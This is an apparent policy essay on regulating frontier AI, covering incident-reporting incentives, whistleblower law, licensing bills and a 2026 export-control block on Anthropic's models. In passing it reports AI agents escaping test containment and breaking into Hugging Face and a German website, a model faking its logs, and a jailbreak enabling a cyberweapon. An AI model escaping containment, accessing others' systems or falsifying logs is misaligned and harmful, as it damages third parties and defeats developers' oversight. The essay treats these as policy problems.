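A company that reports an incident can expect bad publicity, nervous customers and possibly lawsuits, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, California's Attorney General opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Both responses were reasonable, but they gave other companies a reason not to report. When KQED covered the story in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Other developers had probably had some too, and Meta soon disclosed its own.

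An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to stay silent. Suppose Larkfield has had a reportable breakout that no outsider noticed. Reporting it would cost $30 million in lost contracts and legal bills. If the company stays silent, the story has a 10% chance of coming out, and Larkfield would then bear the same $30 million plus a $1 million fine, the most that the state laws allow for a first violation. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $31 million, or $3.1 million, about a tenth of the cost of reporting. For fines alone to make the two costs equal, the fine would have to be $270 million.

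If confidentiality and a promise of leniency cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, and whistleblower protections raise the chance of exposure to 40%, the expected cost of silence is $12 million (0.4 × $30 million) before any fine, so reporting is cheaper. Penalties for silence are still worth having, but they work far better when companies have less to fear from reporting and employees can safely speak up.

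### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA.

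The Federal Aviation Administration began collecting confidential reports in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still report accidents separately.

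Denmark provides unusually clear evidence that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 its parliament made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of punishment, while keeping failure to report an offense. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) found that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of these events can't have tripled in a year, so controllers must have left many unreported before the change. The figures don't prove that flying became safer, but hazards must be known before they can be corrected.

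The state AI laws keep incident reports from the public but not from the officials who enforce the laws. In Illinois, every report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties when a company breaches the law's main duties. In California and New York, another office receives the reports and can pass them to the Attorney General. None of the three laws provides for leniency toward a company that reports promptly.

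Anonymity won't help AI companies as much as it helps pilots. Thousands of crews might have made a particular mistake, but a report about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face could only have come from one company. Limited immunity is more useful. A law could rule out fines for a safety lapse that a company reports on time and in full, while still allowing victims to sue and the state to punish recklessness or concealment. Sending the reports to a body that cannot impose fines, possibly an AI safety institute, would also help. A careless company could keep reporting the same failure to avoid fines, so the immunity should lapse if the company doesn't fix the problem.

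### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can reveal an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who speaks up with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

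But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of Larkfield's safety team would qualify. The network engineer who first saw the strange traffic might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Because the definition of an incident is narrow, a breakout might also not be reportable. The company would then break no reporting duty by keeping quiet about it, so an employee who wanted to disclose it would usually have to show that it revealed a specific and substantial danger.

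SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. Illinois closely copies these rules but also protects disclosures to its own emergency agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would forbid retaliation nationwide, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum it would not require companies to notify employees of their rights or set up an anonymous channel.

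### Near misses

OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, Mission Local reports. Nobody can know whether a report in May would have prevented the July hack, but it would have given officials a reason to ask how OpenAI was containing its tests, and other developers a reason to check their own containment.

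None of the four regimes would clearly have required such a report. The EU's code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident, which is too late for a warning. The federal discussion draft goes further in one respect, because its definition doesn't require actual harm. It would probably have required a report to CAISI on the Hugging Face hack within 15 days. But it leaves out the deception category, so it might not cover a model that faked its logs without escaping.

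Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change officials' understanding of the risk. Unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures could all qualify. They would also let agencies revise the list, since some events become less informative once people understand them. This standard is sensible for rule-makers but too vague for an engineer who has to decide quickly whether to alert the company's lawyers. A short list of events that always count would be easier to follow. It could include theft of model weights, escape from a sandbox and unauthorized access to anyone else's systems, whether or not harm resulted.

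Companies could report serious incidents within 72 hours and lesser events, such as failed escape attempts, in a quarterly summary. A broader duty to report could discourage companies from testing their models rigorously, as capability triggers can. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments.

Political support for wider incident reporting has grown since the summer. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. On November 18, Governor Newsom published recommendations to expand incident reporting, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The legislature would still have to turn them into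 law. Until it does, SB 53 does not require a California developer to report that its model broke into a stranger's computers if the model did so without hurting anyone or concealing what it did.

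## Licensing: permission before release

Under most of the laws described so far, Larkfield can release L4 even if officials object. Under a licensing law, it needs their permission first, and it has to show that the model is acceptable.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the law says that a model may succeed at a certain dangerous task no more than 1% of the time. L4 has failed all 60 of its attempts, which is consistent with any true success rate up to about 5%. These results can't prove that L4 is over the limit or within it, so its release date depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials must prove that L4 exceeds the limit before they can stop it, Larkfield releases it on June 1. If Larkfield must prove that L4 is within the limit, it has to wait until about 240 more attempts have failed.

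The burden of proof matters more when the tests are weak. Britain's AI Security Institute thought the science too immature to certify any model as safe, so a law that required proof of safety would in effect ban release. A workable license has to require something narrower, such as results below a set limit on named tests, safeguards that withstood a specified amount of attack, and a specified level of protection for the model's weights. People might still read the license as a guarantee of safety.

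### The proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of an AI safety package (press release, Targeted News Service). The act would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the current bills, calls this a full licensing regime. In September, Schiff had praised a different idea, placing independent monitors inside every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would also have created an office for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Review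 Office.

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) in November. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on December 2. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this is closer to a veto than a license, because a model that met the standards could go ahead if the Secretary did nothing.

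The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and ban deployment by any developer that failed to cooperate. A developer that cooperated could deploy its model even after a bad result. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, testers would have to use jailbreaks that match or exceed those they expect from real attackers, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not introduce licensing, but the department would use the test data to help design standards and licensing procedures.

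Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported several designs. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the essay called for compulsory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under this proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

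Anthropic's draft bill, which it pitched to Congress that autumn, would allow release by default. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A regulator that had to prove imminent danger would be much weaker than the FAA. Anthropic says the draft represents the framework it published in June.

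In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November), Amodei called for government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but still opposed a general pause.

| Proposal | Who tests | What officials could stop | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Any release they have not approved | The model stays unreleased |
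| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A release that seems unacceptably dangerous | A model that meets the standards can go ahead |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Deployment by a developer that doesn't take part | A developer that takes part can deploy |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | A release or use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes ahead |

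Opponents of model licensing would prefer to license the people who test models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving technical judgments to specialists and having the Commerce Department intervene only against imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues still find it the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

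None of the three would override stronger state laws, a big change from the summer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state auditing duties. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

### Licensing the company or each model

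A company license would work rather like a bank's charter. Officials would examine Larkfield's security, testing staff and safety framework, and Larkfield could then release models without seeking approval for each one. That suits a company that updates its products every week. It also covers dangers that come from the company as a whole, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think matter most. But a well-run company can still train a model far more dangerous than its last one, and officials would have no chance to examine it before release.

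Aviation regulators approve both the design of an aircraft and the factory that builds it. An AI regulator could similarly license a company to make routine releases, but require separate permission for any model that used much more training compute than its predecessor or exceeded a limit on a dangerous-capability test. That would keep the number of applications manageable.

Critics of licensing say large firms welcome the cost because it keeps small rivals out. When Amodei published the June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

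If a license application costs $10 million in testing and legal work, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of that revenue on it. A startup that has spent $150 million training its first frontier model pays the same amount with almost no revenue, though this adds only about 7% to what it has already spent on the model. The delay would cost the startup more than the application. If it spends $15 million a month on staff and computing, a two-month review costs it another $30 million while it has nothing to sell.

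New companies would therefore gain more from a quick decision than from a low fee, and a law could put first-time applicants at the front of the queue. A high compute threshold would exempt most startups. The accusation also fits Anthropic's draft badly, since a veto limited to imminent catastrophe would hardly slow a small rival. But the draft would regulate Anthropic rather lightly, which is a different reason to be careful with a law that a developer wrote.

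### Training, internal use or release

MONITOR would require permission to release a model. SAFE would also have evaluators test models before internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had requested such testing in a September letter to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents, in which models had done damage before their release.

A license to train would come earlier still. Officials would have no finished model to test, so they could judge only the size of the training run, the security of the computers and the company's plan for stopping if something went wrong. This review would be quick because it mostly involves reading documents.

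Requiring a license at an earlier stage can cause longer delays, which matters to people who worry about losing ground to China. Suppose Larkfield is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor. It finishes a new generation every 180 days, and each generation helps build the next. A 75-day review before release delays each product by 75 days, but Larkfield's researchers can use the new model in the meantime, so the delay doesn't accumulate. If the review must come before internal use instead, each generation takes 255 days. After three generations, Larkfield is 225 days behind its old schedule, which is enough to erase its six-month lead.

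This worst case assumes that Larkfield makes no progress during the wait, even though its staff still have the previous model, and that the competitor never slows down. It also leaves out theft, which could end the lead in a day. If the license prevented one theft by making Larkfield protect its weights properly, the delay might well be worth it. Still, the calculation supports Amodei's idea of reserving the wait for much stronger models. If only one generation in three required the wait, Larkfield would lose 75 days instead of 225.

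### The standard for saying yes

With a fixed standard, a developer knows in advance what it has to achieve. If the limit on toxin questions is 40% and L4 scores 35%, Larkfield gets its license. But the standard might be wrong or out of date, and it allows no exceptions. A model that scored 42% would fail even if it had a strong filter and medical researchers badly needed it. An authority that weighs benefits against risks could approve that model for hospitals.

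The same freedom makes favoritism easier. A Commerce Secretary who disliked Larkfield's chief executive could find that L4's benefits fell slightly short, then approve a similar model from a political ally. This objection is serious, but favoritism can also happen without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress reports that in 2026 OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration gave its approval. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize this practice. A statute that required published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would leave less room for favoritism than a private request does.

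In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies insist that the government should write the standards, because companies can't be trusted to set their own rules. Critics fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The danger is real, because the agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers and the private verifiers.

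Government testers would at least avoid the dependence on developers' fees that a private verifier might have. Khan, the critic of OpenAI's blueprint at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That favors SAFE's approach over MONITOR's, though government evaluators would need to rotate just as private ones would.

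Nuclear power illustrates the opposite failure, an agency that is too cautious. Officials have an incentive to be cautious because they are blamed for meltdowns far more than for power stations that never get built. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of the first new American reactors since 1978. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design. It applied to the commission at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that it should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

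The lesson for AI is to hold the licensing office accountable for delays as well as accidents, for instance by having it publish how long each decision took. Licensing doesn't explain all of nuclear power's troubles, though. NuScale's first customers gave up in 2023, after the certification, because the expected cost of their plant had risen so much. A six-year review is bearable for a reactor because it stays in place for decades, but Larkfield would go through twelve generations of models in that time.

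### When the agency misses its deadline

If nobody may release a model without approval, an agency can block a release by not answering. Under a 1938 American law, by contrast, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

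The missed-deadline rule in OpenAI's blueprint resembles the one in the 1938 act but is weaker still, because CAISI could not block a model even if it finished its review on time.

Drug approval also shows that an agency can require explicit approval and work reasonably fast if it has enough funding. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA now aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months of accepting them and on urgent ones within six. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and the company pays it whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

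The comparison fails on speed, because ten months is a very long time for a frontier model. A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas Larkfield might change L4 the following week. AI reviews would have to be much shorter, but they should be affordable. If ten developers each submitted four major models a year, and each review took ten people six weeks, the reviews would require 2,400 weeks of work, or about 50 full-time reviewers. At $400,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year.

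For comparison, the House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors, according to *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Paying 50 reviewers would take a small part of such a budget, but persuading that many experts to turn down jobs at Larkfield would be harder.

Some deadlines will slip anyway, particularly if several companies apply at once. If the agency missed Larkfield's deadline, the law could give Larkfield a temporary license to serve a few hundred vetted customers. Larkfield would earn some revenue, and the agency would still have a reason to finish the review. This would be better than letting Larkfield ask a court to order a decision, because the court might take longer than the review. Larkfield should not get the temporary license if its model had already failed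 a test or if it had caused the delay by withholding access.

### Conditions on a license

A licensing authority could let Larkfield offer L4 to 200 vetted customers for 60 days, and then to everyone if nobody had defeated the toxin filter. It could also forbid Larkfield from publishing the weights or letting L4 launch training runs. Limited release reduces the danger if the authority approves a model it should have refused, and makes it less likely to refuse one it should have approved.

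The SAFE AI Act contains the most ambitious conditions and deals directly with the speed of AI development. Under it, CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to build models. It could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

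A limit on inputs is fairly easy to understand. L4 took 1.06×10^26 operations to train, so if CAISI let Larkfield use at most three times as much for the next model, L5, the limit would be about 3.2×10^26. But Larkfield might find a better algorithm and make a far larger jump in ability within that limit. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but nobody knows exactly how capable L5 will be until Larkfield has trained it. Larkfield could test copies of L5 every two weeks during training and stop training if the results rose too quickly. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit, and it would have to trust the tests.

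Evaluators inside the company would help, since they could see whether people were really supervising the research. But "meaningful" oversight needs a concrete definition. An engineer who approves 500 of L4's code changes a day is technically overseeing them, but doesn't have time to review each one carefully.

Most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. At the recent rate of compute doubling every six months, the largest training runs would by then use eight times as much. Developers already test their models, so a law could require them to hand over the results almost immediately, even though a new office needs time to hire people and write standards. The one exception for urgency is the Secretary's emergency powers, which would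 begin soon after passage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes these powers as targeted authority against serious and immediate danger. In it, Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

### Updates, renewal and withdrawal

A license for L4 is of limited use if Larkfield can change the model a week later without approval. But requiring a new license for every change would be worse. Ten developers that each updated one model weekly would file 520 applications a year, and urgent security fixes would have to wait in the same queue.

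Aviation regulators have long had to decide how closely to review changes to approved designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, and certifying an airliner can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Manufacturers therefore prefer to modify approved designs. The FAA treats a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and larger changes need closer review. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved in about five years as a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s.

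During that process Boeing increased how far a flight-control program could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA engineers learned of the higher figure only after the first of the two crashes. A licensing system depends heavily on how it sorts small changes from large ones, and on whether the company reports a change that grows. Sorting changes is even harder for software like L4, because a little extra training can alter a model's behavior in areas that nobody meant to touch, whereas aircraft engineers can usually calculate what a new part will do.

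The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Larkfield's license could similarly allow weekly updates as long as L4 stayed below 40% on the toxin questions, passed a fixed set of automatic tests and gained no new permissions inside the company.

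The limit has to be a fixed number. Suppose L4 starts at 35% and gains half a point each week. A rule that allowed gains of up to one point over the previous version would never stop it, even though it would reach 40% after ten weeks.

A license could also expire after perhaps a year, which would force the authority to reassess the model with newer tests. Larkfield would have to show that L4 was still acceptable even if it had never changed, since attackers might have found better ways to use it. Officials should be able to withdraw the license sooner if someone steals the weights or defeats the safeguards. Thousands of customers might depend on L4 by then, so Larkfield would need a fallback, normally an older version that already had a license. If Larkfield had published the weights, withdrawing the license would stop its own service but do little to stop other people from running their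 copies.

### Published weights and free speech

Weights published abroad also weaken licensing. An American law can keep foreign companies from selling unlicensed models in the United States and forbid American cloud companies to host them, but it can hardly prevent a student from downloading the files. If a foreign laboratory has already published a model as dangerous as L4, refusing to license L4 protects almost nobody, even though Larkfield loses its sales.

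Supporters of licensing can reply that the refusal still matters while L4 is ahead. If the best foreign model with published weights is six months behind, keeping L4's hacking ability away from the public gives defenders six months to repair their software. The authority should therefore assess how much danger L4 adds to what people can already download, and reassess as foreign models catch up. The delay is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, because six months is enough to fix many software flaws but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

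The First Amendment creates a different problem for a license to publish weights. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Opponents of licensing argue that a file of weights is speech, as a book or a computer program can be. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export license to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

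The comparison with L4 is imperfect because the court stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and people don't read the hundred billion numbers that make up L4 to learn what Larkfield's engineers think. In 2001, another appeals court held that the government could forbid a website to post a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that code was speech but thought the law was aimed at what the program did. A license based on whether L4 can break into computer networks also concerns what the model does. A licensing rule that let officials refuse a model because of political views expressed in its output would be much harder to defend.

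Even if weights count as speech, the government may sometimes require a license for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. It also required the censor, not the filmmaker, to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. If the same rule applied to model weights, licensing would lose the two features that make it stronger than testing: Congress could not make Larkfield prove that L4 was acceptable, and an agency could not refuse a license by not responding.

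Selling access to L4 over the internet looks more like an ordinary business, which governments routinely license. Courts might therefore allow a licensing requirement for Larkfield's paid service but reject one for publishing the model's weights, even though publication is the only step officials can't reverse.

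## How the US government came to control releases in 2026

No American statute requires a license to release a frontier model. But for several weeks in the summer of 2026, the federal government used a law written for exports to decide who could access the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the only known case of a government holding back frontier models.

### From a voluntary program to a ban in ten days

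The government already had early access to some models through CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with five developers. After Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, the White House drafted an executive order that was broader than these agreements. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft asked developers for 90 days of early access. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, President Trump had planned to sign a version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other industry figures.

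On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which cut the period to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else. The order doesn't mention CAISI and only has the agencies consult the Commerce Department through the head of CAISI's parent agency.

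The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though press accounts usually count them back from public release. If Larkfield planned to give L4 to partners on May 18 and to the public on June 1, the government's access could start on April 18, not May 2. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's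 Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the government's records. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, three days after it had launched Fable 5.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks says that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company understood the jailbreak to amount to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

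Two weeks of intense talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The permission extended to those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

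### How an export letter stopped a domestic service

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also privately notify one company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

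The letter affected people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in the next office, the law treats that as an export to China. Lutnick applied the same idea to Anthropic's users, so the company would need a license for Fable to answer a question from a French student in Boston. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it also had to cut off Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

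It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might use the answers to distill its own model. But the deemed-export rule excludes a program's machine-readable form, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered citizens of every foreign country.

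Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible on its face. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about cyberweapons. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government probably had good authority to stop Anthropic from sharing the weights with foreign staff, but a much weaker basis for cutting off ordinary users.

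Anthropic had few quick ways to challenge the letter. It could apply for the license, but Commerce's rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. It could appeal within the department, but that doesn't suspend an order unless the official hearing the appeal agrees. It could also sue, but the Export Control Reform Act largely exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets a company ask a judge to strike down an arbitrary or unexplained decision. That would leave Anthropic to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. If it kept the models running while it sued, it would risk large fines, and its executives could face prison.

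MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, a customer whose platform depended on Fable 5, sued instead, asking a court to overturn the order and grant a preliminary injunction. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which made an injunction largely unnecessary.

### GPT-5.6 and the threat of another letter

OpenAI faced no public order, but it said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because he had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites a report of July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

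A calculation with invented numbers shows why a company might agree. Suppose officials ask Larkfield to delay L4's general release by 12 days, at a cost of $3 million a day, or $36 million. If Larkfield refuses, it might receive a letter that shuts L4 down for 18 days. A shutdown costs more per day than a delay because customers already depend on the model, so suppose it costs $10 million a day, or $180 million. Larkfield would expect to lose less by accepting the delay if it thought the chance of such a letter was above 20%. A strong legal case would hardly change this, since the 18 days would probably be over before a court gave a final ruling.

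The government therefore doesn't need to send many letters, or even mention them. Dean Ball, who has argued alongside Ramakrishnan for regulating companies rather than models, predicted this when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that the program was really an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. OpenAI may also have cooperated for other reasons, such as because it shared the government's concern or wanted its business. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

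The approvals continued after July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of government records that Protect Democracy obtained through its lawsuit. The index lists 28 messages, sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The names came from confidential customer lists sent to the White House cyber office, so officials were deciding which of a company's customers could have the product first.

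### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials presented the final version to selected companies, which could not scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that even the companies that attended therefore have to rely largely on memory.

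Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings.

| Question | Reported or published | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; open models are exempt | The classified cyber threshold; any clear definition of "state-of-the-art" |
| Criteria | Up to 30 days of government access, secure storage and detailed access logs | What a model must achieve before officials clear it; how they choose trusted partners |
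| Agency in charge | The NSA director designates covered models; officials from several agencies review them | Who makes the final decision |
| Allied governments | The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond | Whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner; whether developers may share covered models with one |

How the framework treats allies matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers for access to models. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so either the framework allows some sharing or it did not cover that model.

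The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, citing national security among other grounds. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records. In August, however, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified material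 to everyone. The government also withheld its record on the program's legal authority, a draft executive order from May.

### The defense of acting quickly and in private

The best defense of the June letter is that no other tool was as fast. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model, so if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting months for a published rule would have made no sense. Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models or obtain them through others, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

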